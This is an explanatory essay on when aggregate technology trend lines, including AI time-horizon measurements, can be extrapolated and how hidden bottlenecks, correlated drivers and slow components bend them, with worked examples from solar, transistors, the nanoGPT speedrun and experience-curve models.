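# When aggregate capability trend lines can be trusted and when hidden bottlenecks break them

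## Trend lines, their components and bottlenecks

An aggregate trend line shows how one measure of overall performance or cost changes over time, and it combines the effects of many parts. Forecasters often simply extend the line through past points into the future, and sometimes this works for decades. Three lines that stayed straight for years often come up in arguments about technology. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* reports that the price of solar modules fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, by about a fifth for each doubling of the capacity installed worldwide. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* reports that the average number of transistors on a microprocessor rose from 2,308 in 1971 to 58.2 billion in 2021. The time horizon of AI systems is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, at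 which a system has a predicted 50% chance of success. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

An aggregate trend line can be straight because every component is improving at a similar pace, or because a few are improving quickly while others stand still without yet holding back the total. The trend may well continue in the first case, but in the second it will slow once the stalled components start to limit the total. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the components combine.

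### Logarithmic charts and doubling time

Equal distances up an ordinary vertical axis represent equal amounts added, while on a logarithmic axis they represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so on a logarithmic axis it climbs by the same height in each stretch and its points fall on a straight line. Conversely, a straight line on such an axis means a constant growth rate, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains.

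The doubling time is the time that such a quantity takes to double. If y₀ is the starting value and T the doubling time, the value after time t is

y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/T)

and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

log₂ y(t) = log₂ y₀ + t/T

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. Two points are enough to find T: count the doublings between them and divide the elapsed time by that number. The transistor count grew by a factor of about 25 million between 1971 and 2021. That is 24.6 doublings, and fifty years divided by 24.6 gives a doubling time of 2.03 years. The same arithmetic shows why so much hangs on the AI line. At seven months per doubling, ten doublings take a little under six years and multiply the time horizon by 1,024, which turns a one-hour task into about half a year of full-time human work.

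The solar line's horizontal axis shows cumulative capacity instead of time, also on a logarithmic scale. The line is an experience curve, in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative output. A straight line on these axes is a power law, with cost proportional to (cumulative output)^(−α), so each doubling multiplies cost by 2^(−α). *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 0.8 as a typical value for that factor, which means the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th. If cumulative output doubles at regular intervals, cost also falls by a regular percentage per year, and the experience curve becomes an exponential trend in time.

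Small differences in slope add up to large differences in the forecast. The 20% learning rate for solar is an average over several studies. Installed capacity doubled almost 21 times between 1976 and 2019. If the price had fallen by exactly 20% with each doubling, a watt would have cost about $1.00 in 2019. It actually cost $0.38, which means the price fell by about 24% per doubling.

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios, but equal ratios need not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going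 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart.

### How parts combine into a whole

A component is one of the parts, steps or skills whose costs or performances combine into the aggregate. In the model of McNerney and colleagues, a component can be a single step such as "move a box across a room", which a factory first does with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. Engineers have some choice in how finely they divide a technology into components. They can treat a car's electrical system as one component or list every part in it, and McNerney and colleagues note that this choice generally changes their measure of a design's complexity.

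A driver is a cause of improvement, such as better algorithms, smaller transistors or more compute (the amount of calculation used to train AI systems or run experiments). Some drivers improve a single component, while a shared driver improves many at once, so their improvements are not independent even when they look like separate lines of progress.

Components combine in three basic ways. They may add, as the costs of materials, labour and machinery add up to the cost of a product. They may multiply, as efficiency gains usually do. If a programmer halves the number of operations a program needs, and a new chip performs twice as many operations per second, the program runs four times as fast. Or the weakest component may limit the whole, as the slowest station sets the pace of an assembly line.

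The difference is easiest to see with two parts, A and B. Each doubles in performance every year until B stops improving while A keeps doubling. For costs, "doubling" means that the part becomes half as expensive.

If the two multiply, the whole quadrupled every year before B stopped improving and doubles every year afterward. On a logarithmic chart, the slope immediately halves, but the line still rises. If the weaker part sets the level, and A and B were equal when B stopped, the whole stops improving at once and the line goes flat. A total cost changes more gradually. Before B stopped, the total halved every year, whatever the shares of the two parts. Afterward, its yearly fall depends on B's share of the total, which grows every year because A keeps shrinking. The table follows two such totals, one in which B made up half of the cost when it stopped and one in which it made up 1%.

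| Year | Product of A and B | Weaker of A and B | Total cost, B at 50% when it stops | Total cost, B at 1% when it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year before B stops | ×4 | ×2 | −50% | −50% |
| 1st year after | ×2 | ×1 | −25% | −49.5% |
| 2nd year after | ×2 | ×1 | −16.7% | −49.0% |
| 3rd year after | ×2 | ×1 | −10% | −48.1% |
| 5th year after | ×2 | ×1 | −2.9% | −43.0% |
| 8th year after | ×2 | ×1 | −0.4% | −21.8% |

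In the cost columns, the percentage fall in a total is the average of the percentage falls in its parts, weighted by each part's share of the total. If B is 1% of the total and stays constant while A is 99% and halves, the total falls by 0.99 × 50%, or 49.5%.

In the example, A and B improve for separate reasons. If they instead shared a single cause of improvement, both would stop improving when that cause ran out, and their product would go from quadrupling each year to not growing.

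Real aggregates mix the rules. When every step of a task must succeed, the probabilities of success multiply, but none of them can rise above 1. If an AI system gets one step right only 10% of the time, it cannot complete the whole task more than 10% of the time, however good it becomes at the other steps. The result is much like the weakest-part rule. Research is somewhat similar. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents were helping the company's researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but that the company expected overall progress to lag behind these measures because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. People at the company still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

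### Bottlenecks that do not show

A bottleneck is the component or input that most limits further improvement of the whole. One way to measure this is to ask by what percentage the whole would improve if a single component became 1% better. If the components multiply, the answer is 1% for each of them, so a component that stops improving no longer contributes growth but does not hold the others back. If they add, the answer is roughly the component's share of the total. If the weakest component sets the level of the whole, the answer is 1% for that component and zero for the rest. The term "bottleneck" fits this last case best. In a sum, a bottleneck develops gradually as the stalled component becomes a larger share of the remaining total.

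This is also why a bottleneck can escape notice. In the last column of the table, B stops improving for good in the first year, yet the trend line barely changes. Extending the old trend for three years would predict a cost of 12.5 (from a starting point of 100), against an actual cost of 13.4. Most forecasters would be very happy with that 7% error. After eight years the same extrapolation gives 0.39 against an actual 1.39, and the total can never fall below 1 however much A improves. The bottleneck was visible from the first year in the breakdown of the cost, but hardly at all in the total.

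Under the weakest-part rule, there may be no warning. If B stops improving when it is eight times ahead of A, A remains the weaker part for three more years, and the whole keeps doubling every year. Then A catches up with B and growth stops abruptly. No fit to the earlier points could have revealed this, because those points depend only on A.

Noise makes a small change of slope even harder to detect, and measurements of the AI time horizon are very noisy. Even after METR enlarged its task suite (the fixed set of tasks it uses to estimate the horizon) in January 2026, the upper bound for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. That is a difference of about 1.2 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the old pace. One model's score is therefore weak evidence of whether the trend has begun to slow, and scores from several successive models are needed to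 tell.

### Two kinds of failure

In the failures described so far, the trend line bends away from the forecast, and the error eventually shows on the chart. A trend line can also fail less visibly, by continuing as predicted while no longer tracking the ability that people care about.

In the two-part example, suppose that useful work requires both A and B, but the measure includes only A. If B stops growing, useful work stops growing too, while the measured line keeps doubling. B's share of the measured total is effectively zero, so it can never slow the measured trend.

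Whether something like this is happening to the AI time horizon is still disputed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than paid work because they are self-contained, they come with clear instructions, and a computer can check the result. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when the scoring was holistic instead of automatic. In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential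 gains in some abilities and weaker results on tasks that call for judgment. When models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

Figures from inside the AI companies point in a similar direction. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that take a human two to four hours. METR, by contrast, had warned since May 2026 that its suite could no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the models and tasks differ and researchers choose what to delegate to an agent. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, nevertheless calculates from data of this kind that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons forecasters infer from benchmark scores are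 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's.

A gap of that size does not by itself show that the line has failed in the second sense. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and it found similar exponential trends at different levels in the other domains it studied. If real research work trails the benchmark by a factor of 33 but grows at the same rate, the two lines run parallel on a logarithmic chart, and the benchmark is a good guide with a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so the delay is just under three years at seven months per doubling, and under two years at the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America gives for the original plot.

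A widening gap would break the link. Naam argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. Four months at one company is a short record for settling the question, but the slope of the real-work line is the right thing to look at.

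## Why many independent improvements produce a steady trend

When separate improvements multiply, their logarithms add. A program that becomes 10% faster and then another 20% faster runs 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32 times as fast, and ln 1.1 + ln 1.2 = 0.0953 + 0.1823 = 0.2776, which is ln 1.32. On a logarithmic chart, a year's growth is therefore the sum of the log gains from each improvement. For small improvements, the log gain is almost the same as the percentage gain, so a log gain of 0.01 is about 1%.

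According to the law of large numbers, the average of many independent random amounts tends to be close to its expected value, and to get closer as the number of amounts grows. According to the central limit theorem, their sum roughly follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, whatever the distributions of the individual amounts, as long as their variances are finite and no small group of them dominates the sum.

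Suppose engineers try 100 independent improvements a year, with an average log gain of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02. This would be the case if four attempts in five achieved nothing and the fifth gave a log gain of 0.05. The expected log growth for the year is 100 × 0.01 = 1.0, a factor of about 2.7, or a doubling about every eight months. Because the attempts are independent, their variances add, so the year's log growth has a variance of 100 × 0.02² = 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard deviation is therefore only 20% of the average for the whole year, compared with 200% for a single attempt.

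In a typical year, performance would grow by a factor of between 2.2 and 3.3. Growth would fall below half the usual amount about once in 160 years. Over a decade, good and bad years largely cancel, and the standard deviation of the average yearly growth falls to 0.063. If the average gain and the number of attempts stayed the same, someone who knew nothing about any particular project could still forecast the ten-year total on the logarithmic scale to within about 6%.

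### A small correlation puts a floor under the noise

All this depends on independence. If every pair of N improvements has a correlation of ρ, and each improvement has a standard deviation of s, the variance of the sum is

N × s² × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

With 100 improvements and a correlation of 0.1, the bracket is 10.9, so the variance rises from 0.04 to 0.436 and the standard deviation from 0.2 to about 0.66. Growth then falls below half its usual rate in more than one year in five. A correlation of 0.1 is hard to notice between two projects, since the outcome of one accounts for only 1% of the variance in the other. But 100 projects form 4,950 pairs, and each pair's small correlation adds to the variance of the total.

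Adding more improvements hardly helps. The table shows the standard deviation of yearly growth when expected growth is held at 1.0 a year and divided into more and smaller improvements, each with a standard deviation of twice its average.

| Improvements per year | Independent | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
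| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

The standard deviation in the last column can never fall below 0.63, the value for ten independent improvements. In general, improvements with a pairwise correlation of ρ average out no better than 1/ρ independent ones, however many there are.

Correlations come from shared drivers, such as a common research budget or, in AI, a common supply of compute. If a shared driver's ups and downs last a year each, they appear as scatter around the trend line and mostly cancel over a decade. If the driver instead stays in one state for the whole decade, the yearly scatter is only 0.19, slightly less than in the independent case, and the line looks straight. But the slope is then a single draw from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.63. When the driver changes, the slope changes too, and the earlier scatter gives no indication of how large that change could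 be.

### The effective number of drivers

Independent drivers also average out badly when their sizes are very unequal. The effective number of drivers measures this, and it equals 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each driver's share of total growth. If one driver supplies half of the growth and ten others supply 5% each, the squares add up to 0.25 + 10 × 0.0025 = 0.275. The effective number is then 1 / 0.275 ≈ 3.6, so the eleven drivers average out no better than 3.6 equal ones would.

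The shares are squared because the calculation uses variance. If each driver's contribution varies independently by the same percentage, the total varies by that percentage times the square root of the sum of squared shares. If each contribution varies by 40%, the total in the example varies by 21%, compared with 12% for eleven equal drivers. Splitting the small drivers into more, smaller ones does little to reduce this variation. If 100 of them supply 0.5% each, the effective number of drivers rises only to 3.96, and it can't exceed 4 while one driver supplies half of the growth.

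This formula ignores correlation between drivers. It gives eleven equal drivers an effective number of 11 even if all of them would stop when funding ran out.

### Heavy tails and Gabaix's "granular" economy

Economists faced the same problem when explaining why whole economies fluctuate. If a country has a million firms of equal size and the output of each varies independently by 12% a year, national output should vary by 12% divided by the square root of a million, or 0.012%. The actual figure is around 1%. The usual explanation was that shocks such as wars, inflation and policy changes hit all firms together, so their outputs are correlated.

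Another explanation, proposed in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011), is that a few firms are so large that their individual gains and losses do not average out. Firm sizes follow a power law, in which the chance that a firm is larger than x is proportional to x^(−ζ). The smaller the exponent ζ, the more common very large firms are. For American firms, ζ is about 1.06.

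The largest of N firms is typically about the size that a firm has a 1-in-N chance of exceeding, which is proportional to N^(1/ζ). If ζ is above 1, total output grows in proportion to N, so the largest firm's share shrinks like 1/N^(1−1/ζ). If ζ is between 1 and 2, the largest few firms dominate the sum of squared shares, so the variation of the total shrinks at the same slow rate. At ζ = 1, average firm size grows in proportion to ln N, and the variation falls only as 1/ln N.

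| Exponent ζ | Variation of the total falls as | Reduction when N goes from 100 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 1/√N | 100-fold |
| 1.5 | 1/N^(1/3) | 22-fold |
| 1 | 1/ln N | 3-fold |

When the exponent is below 2, the amount of variation also depends on how large the top few firms happen to be, so it can differ a good deal between two countries with the same number of firms.

For the United States in 2008, Gabaix calculated a square root of the sum of squared shares of 5.3%. Multiplied by 12%, that gives a variation in productivity growth of 0.63% a year. America has several million firms, but an economy of about 360 equal firms would vary as much. Economists expect such shocks to spread in ways that raise the figure to the order of magnitude of the observed fluctuations. Gabaix also tested the idea more directly and found that the separate movements of the 100 largest firms could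 account for about a third of the variation in American output growth. That leaves two thirds for other causes, including shared shocks. di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) showed that shocks to large firms also help explain why small countries have more volatile economies than large ones.

The same arithmetic applies to improvements in a technology, although a firm keeps its size from year to year and an improvement happens only once. If the log gains of improvements have a power-law tail with an exponent between 1 and 2, their variance is infinite and the usual central limit theorem doesn't apply. The largest gain then remains a noticeable part of the total even after thousands of improvements. McNerney and colleagues found a related result in their model of interacting components, where a technology improves steadily if its cost is spread evenly across many components and erratically if a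 few components make up most of it.

### A smooth line still needs a supply of improvements

Averaging over many independent improvements keeps growth close to its expected value. It doesn't affect next year's expected value, which depends on how many improvements people find and how large they are.

In the first example, suppose that the number of available improvements falls by 10% every year while the average gain stays at 0.01. Expected growth is 1.0 in the first year, 0.9 in the second and 0.81 in the third. The drop in the second year is half of one standard deviation, too small to distinguish from noise. By the eighth year expected growth is 0.48, and the slowdown is clear. The expected log gains over all years add up to no more than 10, a total factor of about 22,000. The trend slows smoothly because the gains still average out as the number of improvements falls.

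A single driver that grows on a schedule can also produce a smooth trend line, so smoothness does not prove that there were many drivers. For example, a budget that a company triples every year gives a straight line on a log scale without any averaging. A smooth line does rule out past growth from a few large, irregular jumps.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

Training a small language model is one of the very few technologies with a complete public list of improvements, thanks to a contest called the nanoGPT speedrun. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) set the task of training a model on eight Nvidia H100 chips, as fast as possible, until its loss on a set of web text is no higher than 3.28. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The starting point was a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and others, which took 45 minutes in May 2024. Contestants may change almost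 anything except the data. Each record usually starts from the code of the last, so the speedups multiply.

*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the record time to 6.7 seconds on October 28, 2026, after nearly 100 records. This brought the total speedup to 400-fold in 29 months. The times Jordan and Brunborg list include 92 speedups, with a combined log gain of 6.0 excluding two changes in the timing rules.

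Of the 76 records since January 2025, 71 cut the time by less than 5%, and the median cut was 1.1%. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an analysis of the same contest, found that the vast majority of records in the contest's track for larger models were also modest improvements on the previous one. The pace of progress was very uneven, even though most of the steps were small.

| Period | Record time | Speedups | Total log gain | Average log gain |
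|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes to 2.9 minutes | 20 | 2.73 | 0.137 |
| February 2025 to March 2026 | 3.0 minutes to 86 seconds | 56 | 0.74 | 0.013 |
| March to October 2026 | 86 seconds to 6.7 seconds | 16 | 2.55 | 0.160 |

In the first period, contestants were largely catching up with published work. METR (2026) classified the 77 records up to March 2026 by the origin of their ideas. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made the program 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques 3.0 times, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, the directly borrowed techniques account for more than half of the progress. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an invention, the Muon optimizer, which is a procedure for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training. Contestants drew on the same limited stock of published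 techniques, and the average gain in the second period was a tenth of that in the first, even though a third of the later records contained new inventions.

The second period looks most like the textbook case. The log gains averaged 0.013 with a standard deviation of 0.010, and the largest cut was 5.3%. If 56 such gains were independent, their total would vary by only about 10%. But the record did not fall steadily over time. It was 179.8 seconds after the rules changed in February 2025 and still 178 seconds in mid-July. Then it fell quickly, as the title of *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* indicates, through changes worth between half a second and four seconds each. The improvements arrived unevenly, and averaging over their sizes doesn't smooth out their timing. In the example of 100 improvements a year, if the number of improvements varies with a standard deviation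 of 50, the standard deviation of growth rises from 0.2 to 0.54.

The third period shows the effect of a heavy tail. Extending the second period's pace to the end of October 2026 gives a record of about a minute, but the last two records cut the time by 41% and then by 83%. The 83% cut came from Brunborg, who noticed that the machine's ordinary processors were mostly idle and used them to build a lookup table of which words or word fragments tend to follow a given sequence in the training data. The model receives the most likely continuations as hints and learns how much to trust them. This idea accounts for about 30% of all the progress since 2024, measured in logarithms. The 91 earlier speedups had an effective number of about 19, and adding this one lowers it to about 9.

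The log makes the process look more efficient than it was because, as METR points out, it contains only ideas that worked. Nobody knows how many attempts failed before each record. The gains also may not transfer to much larger models, since the model has only 124 million parameters and some tricks may not work at larger scales. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that the computation needed to train a model of this kind fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2026. That is far slower than the contest's first months but not far from its second period, when the training time fell by a factor of nearly 1.9 a year.

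According to the same analysis, the contest should eventually reach a limit, though perhaps only after several more orders of magnitude. One reason is that some steps take a fixed amount of time. One second of data loading was 0.04% of the original 45 minutes but is 15% of a 6.7-second run, so a step that hardly mattered in 2024 could soon become the main limit on speed.

### Smooth learning curves from abrupt skills

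A different kind of smooth curve appears when developers make a language model larger or train it for longer. The model's loss falls along a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, even though particular abilities often seem to appear suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) offers an explanation. It supposes that a network's knowledge comes in discrete skills, each of which the network either has or lacks, and that the network learns them in order of how often they are useful for predicting text.

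Rank the skills from the most to the least frequently needed, and let the k-th skill matter in a fraction of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant. A model that has learned the first n skills still does badly wherever it needs one of the others. Its remaining loss, above some minimum that no model can beat, is the sum of the frequencies from skill n + 1 onward:

loss(n) ∝ (n+1)^(−(α+1)) + (n+2)^(−(α+1)) + … ≈ n^(−α) / α

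The loss follows a power law in n, the number of skills learned, so learning the n-th skill removes a fraction of about α/n of the remaining loss. If α is 1, the tenth skill removes about 10% and the hundredth about 1%, and the steps soon become too small to see.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem made up of many small, separate tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each task abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly at the predicted rate. Nobody has a list of the skills in real language models, so the researchers grouped predictions by how similarly each would change the model's parameters in training and treated each group as a skill. They found tentative evidence that the groups' frequencies roughly followed the expected power law. This evidence is weaker because the groups depend on the sorting method. Ren, Nichani and colleagues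 (2025) later proved, in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, that a two-layer network can learn each of many hidden signals in a sharp transition while its total error follows a smooth power law.

The frequencies in this model also have a heavy tail, but the curve does not jump as the speedrun record did, because the network learns the most useful skills first. Every later step is therefore small compared with the loss that remains. Speedrun contestants do not find ideas in order of size, and they found the largest one last.

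Like the speedrun, the loss curve depends on a continuing supply of improvements. It stays straight only while there are unlearned skills whose frequencies follow the same power law, and it would bend if those skills ran out or their frequencies fell faster. It is also a poor predictor of when a model will learn a particular skill. With α equal to 1, learning the thousandth skill lowers the remaining loss by 0.1%, which is too little to see on the chart, even if a user was waiting for that skill.

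## How the slowest-improving part comes to dominate

Averaging over many independent gains keeps a trend line smooth, but it doesn't help with a part of the total that none of those gains affect. For example, a product might cost 100, of which 90 halves every two years and 10 never falls.

| Year | Falling part | Total | Fall in total over two years | Share of the fixed part | Line fitted to the first three totals |
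|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 100 | | 10% | 98.8 |
| 2 | 45 | 55 | 45% | 18% | 56.3 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 41% | 31% | 32.1 |
| 6 | 11.3 | 21.3 | 35% | 47% | 18.3 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 15.6 | 26% | 64% | 10.4 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 18% | 78% | 5.9 |

On a logarithmic chart, the first three totals fall almost on a straight line. The best-fitting line passes within 2.5% of each, and most real cost data are far noisier than that. Extended to year 10, the line gives 5.9, which is less than half the actual total and less than the cost of the fixed part alone.

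If the fixed part starts as a share f of the total and the rest halves every T years, the two parts are equal after T × log₂((1 − f)/f) years, and the fixed part is larger from then on. In the example this takes 6.3 years. It would take 13.3 years if the fixed part had started at 1% of the total, and 19.9 years if it had started at 0.1%. Starting with a fixed part one tenth the size delays this point by only about 3.3 halvings.

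The slow part may also improve. If the 10 halved every ten years, the two parts would be equal after about eight years, and the total would then settle onto a new straight line with a halving time of ten years instead of two. A forecaster who saw only the later years would find a steady exponential trend.

Computer scientists know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the steps a machine must do one after another limit what extra processors can achieve. If a fraction p of a program's running time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole program becomes

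1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

times faster. With p = 0.9, doubling the speed of the improvable part makes the program 1.82 times faster, which is 100/55. Making that part 32 times faster gives a speedup of 7.8, or 100/12.8, and no value of s can take it past 10. The one second of data loading in the 6.7-second nanoGPT record caps all further speedups of the other steps at 6.7-fold. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed workload, however. People with faster machines often take on larger problems, in which the sequential steps can take up a smaller share of the time.

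### Component learning

Ferioli, Schoots and van der Zwaan (2009), in *Use and limitations of learning curves for energy technology policy*, applied the same reasoning to experience curves. They split the cost of a technology into a part that follows its own experience curve and a part that stays constant:

C(x) = αC₀ × (x/x₀)^(−b) + (1 − α)C₀

Here C₀ is the cost when cumulative output is x₀, α is the share of C₀ from the part whose cost falls with output, and b sets that part's learning rate, the percentage by which its cost falls with each doubling of cumulative output.

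Some parts hardly improve because they have already been produced for so long. The world has made so much steel that even a great many new wind turbines barely add to the cumulative total. Rotor blades have a much shorter production history, so each new wind farm can add noticeably to the experience of making them.

Ferioli and his co-authors calculated the total cost of an imaginary technology in which 60% of the initial cost had a learning rate of 19% and the other 40% never fell. Over a thousandfold increase in output, a straight line on logarithmic axes accounted for 95% of the variation in total cost (R² = 0.95), as good a fit as in many published experience curves. But the line's learning rate was 7%, which matches neither part. Extending the line over another thousandfold increase in output gives a cost below a quarter of the starting level, while the two-part formula gives 41%.

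They then fitted a single straight line to historical gas turbine prices, which gave a learning rate of 13% and an R² of 0.95. Other researchers had broken the line in two, with a learning rate of 19% before the break and 10% after it. The two-part formula reached an R² of 0.97 without a break, using a 24% learning rate for 80% of the initial cost and holding the other 20% fixed.

The past data barely distinguish the two formulas, whose R² values differ by only 0.02, but their long-run predictions are very different. If both start from the same price, both predict about 25% of it after a thousandfold increase in output. After a further thousandfold increase, the straight line predicts 6% and the two-part formula 20%.

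The gas-turbine result is suggestive at best. Ferioli and colleagues chose the 80/20 split because it fitted the prices best, without examining the turbines' components, and adding an adjustable number to a formula usually improves the fit a little. They also looked for evidence of component learning in 108 older studies of learning rates, where the average rate was 19%. If many technologies contained parts that don't get cheaper with experience, low rates should be more common than high ones. The distribution leaned that way, but by no more than chance could produce.

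*Component-learning for energy technologies* (Ferioli, Schoots and van der Zwaan, 2009) found that builders of hydrogen plants had learned to build them more cheaply, but that this led to no observable improvement in the cost of the entire production process.

Wind power as a whole can improve faster than any of its parts, which is impossible when the parts simply add up. In the figures that Ferioli and his co-authors collected, the average learning rate was 7% for manufacturing turbines, 9% for turbines installed and ready to run, and 13% for the electricity they generated. A more advanced blade may cost more to make and still lower the cost of each kilowatt-hour by catching more wind. The gains from cheaper turbines and from higher output per turbine multiply, so a forecaster who only added up the turbine's parts would have been too pessimistic.

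### A model of trial and error

Component learning takes each part's experience curve as given. McNerney and colleagues tried to explain where the curve comes from and what sets its slope. Their model represents a technology as n components whose costs add up to the total. An n-by-n dependency matrix, which engineers call a design structure matrix, records which components affect which. A mark in row i and column j means that changing component j also changes the cost of component i. Every component affects itself.

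In the simplest version each component affects d components, counting itself. Innovation then proceeds by repeated attempts:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Use the matrix to find the cluster of components that it affects.
3. Draw a new random cost for every component in the cluster.
4. If the cluster's new total is lower than its old one, keep all the new costs. Otherwise discard them all.

The economist John Muth had solved the case of a single component in 1986. Suppose that new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the current cost is c. A new draw beats it with probability c, and a successful draw lowers the cost by c/2 on average. The expected fall per attempt is therefore c²/2. Treating c as a smoothly changing quantity gives

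dc/dt = −c²/2

whose solution falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts. The exact average is 1/(1 + t). (The shortcut gives the right power of t but twice the right level, because the average of c² is larger than the square of the average c.) After 9 attempts the expected cost is 0.1, after 99 it is 0.01, and after 999 it is 0.001. Every success still halves the cost on average, but each halving of the cost also halves the chance that the next attempt succeeds. Doubling the number of attempts therefore halves the cost, which is an experience curve with a learning rate of 50%.

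Clusters make success much rarer. With the same uniform draws, one component that costs 0.1 has a 10% chance of improving at each attempt. Two linked components that cost 0.1 each improve only if their new costs add up to less than 0.2, which happens 2% of the time. For four linked components the chance is about 0.1%. In general the chance is proportional to C^d, where C is the cluster's total cost, and the average saving is proportional to C. McNerney and his co-authors also allowed cheap designs to be scarcer than in the uniform case. They assumed that the chance of drawing a cost below c is proportional to c^γ for small c, so a higher γ means a harder problem. Then

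dC/dt = −K × C^(γd + 1)

where K is a constant, and for large t the cost falls as t^(−1/(γd)). If γd is 1, the learning rate is Muth's 50%. If γd is 3, it is about 20%, the typical figure in studies of real technologies. The number of components n affects how long the curve takes to reach its final slope but not the slope itself.

### The slowest component sets the slope

In real designs some components affect many others and some affect few. A component can become cheaper when engineers redesign it, but also when they redesign any other component that affects it. Its easiest route to improvement is the smallest cluster that contains it. If d_j is the size of the cluster that component j affects, the size of component i's easiest route is

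d_i^min = the smallest d_j among all components j that affect i

and the design complexity d* is the largest d_i^min in the whole design. In every case that McNerney and his co-authors simulated, the cost eventually fell as t^(−1/(γd*)). The component whose easiest route is hardest sets the long-run slope.

For example, suppose that a change to A affects only A, a change to B affects A and B, and a change to C affects all three. The easiest ways to improve A, B and C then affect 1, 2 and 3 components respectively, so d* is 3, and with γ = 1 the total cost eventually falls by 21% with each doubling of attempts. If engineers standardised the connection between C and A so that changing C affected only B and C, d* would fall to 2 and the rate would rise to 29%. In the original design, cheaper ways of making A would lower the total cost for a while but leave the long-run rate at 21%.

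Whether progress looks steady depends on how many components tie for slowest. In one of the seven-component designs that McNerney and his co-authors simulated, four components tied, each with an easiest route of size 2. Together they came to make up most of the cost, and because their separate drops averaged out, the total cost followed its power law closely.

In another design, component 7's easiest route to improvement had size 4, and the next slowest component's had size 2. Component 7 gradually became almost the whole cost, and the curve turned into a staircase. With uniform draws, a successful redesign of a four-part cluster cuts the dominant part to a fifth of its old cost on average. The three small parts also become more expensive, but they have easier routes and soon become cheap again. The chance of another success is proportional to the fourth power of the cost, so it is now about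 600 times smaller. The curve therefore drops sharply and then stays flat for far longer than before.

Just after such a drop, the next slowest component matters for a time and the cost falls faster than the long-run rate. Then component 7 dominates again and the line goes flat. A slope measured over a short stretch could be nearly zero or very steep, and neither would predict the next decade well.

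### Assumptions and evidence

The model leaves out much of real engineering. Inventors in the model try designs at random and learn nothing from failures, whereas real engineers use science and past designs. The dependency matrix never changes, although many advances consist of rearranging the design. New costs can come arbitrarily close to zero, so nothing in the model matches the fixed 10 in the opening example. The closest equivalent is a component with a very high γ.

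The formula is also hard to test. Nobody counts attempts at innovation, so researchers must use a substitute such as cumulative production, research spending or time. γ is hard to measure separately, so almost any single experience curve could fit the formula with a suitable γ. The useful test is to compare many technologies and see whether those with more interactions between parts improve more slowly.

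Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, made that comparison for 27 technologies whose performance had improved by 3% to 65% a year. Few dependency matrices exist, so they took the 100 most cited patents for each technology and counted six words, such as "prevent", "overcome" and "undesirable", that tend to appear where an inventor describes one part interfering with another. Aircraft, power transmission and flywheels had the highest counts, while CT scanners, superconductors and MRI had the lowest. The improvement rate correlated at 0.56 with the inverse of the count, as the theory predicts, and the correlation stayed between 0.41 and 0.81 in 20 random subsets of 14 technologies.

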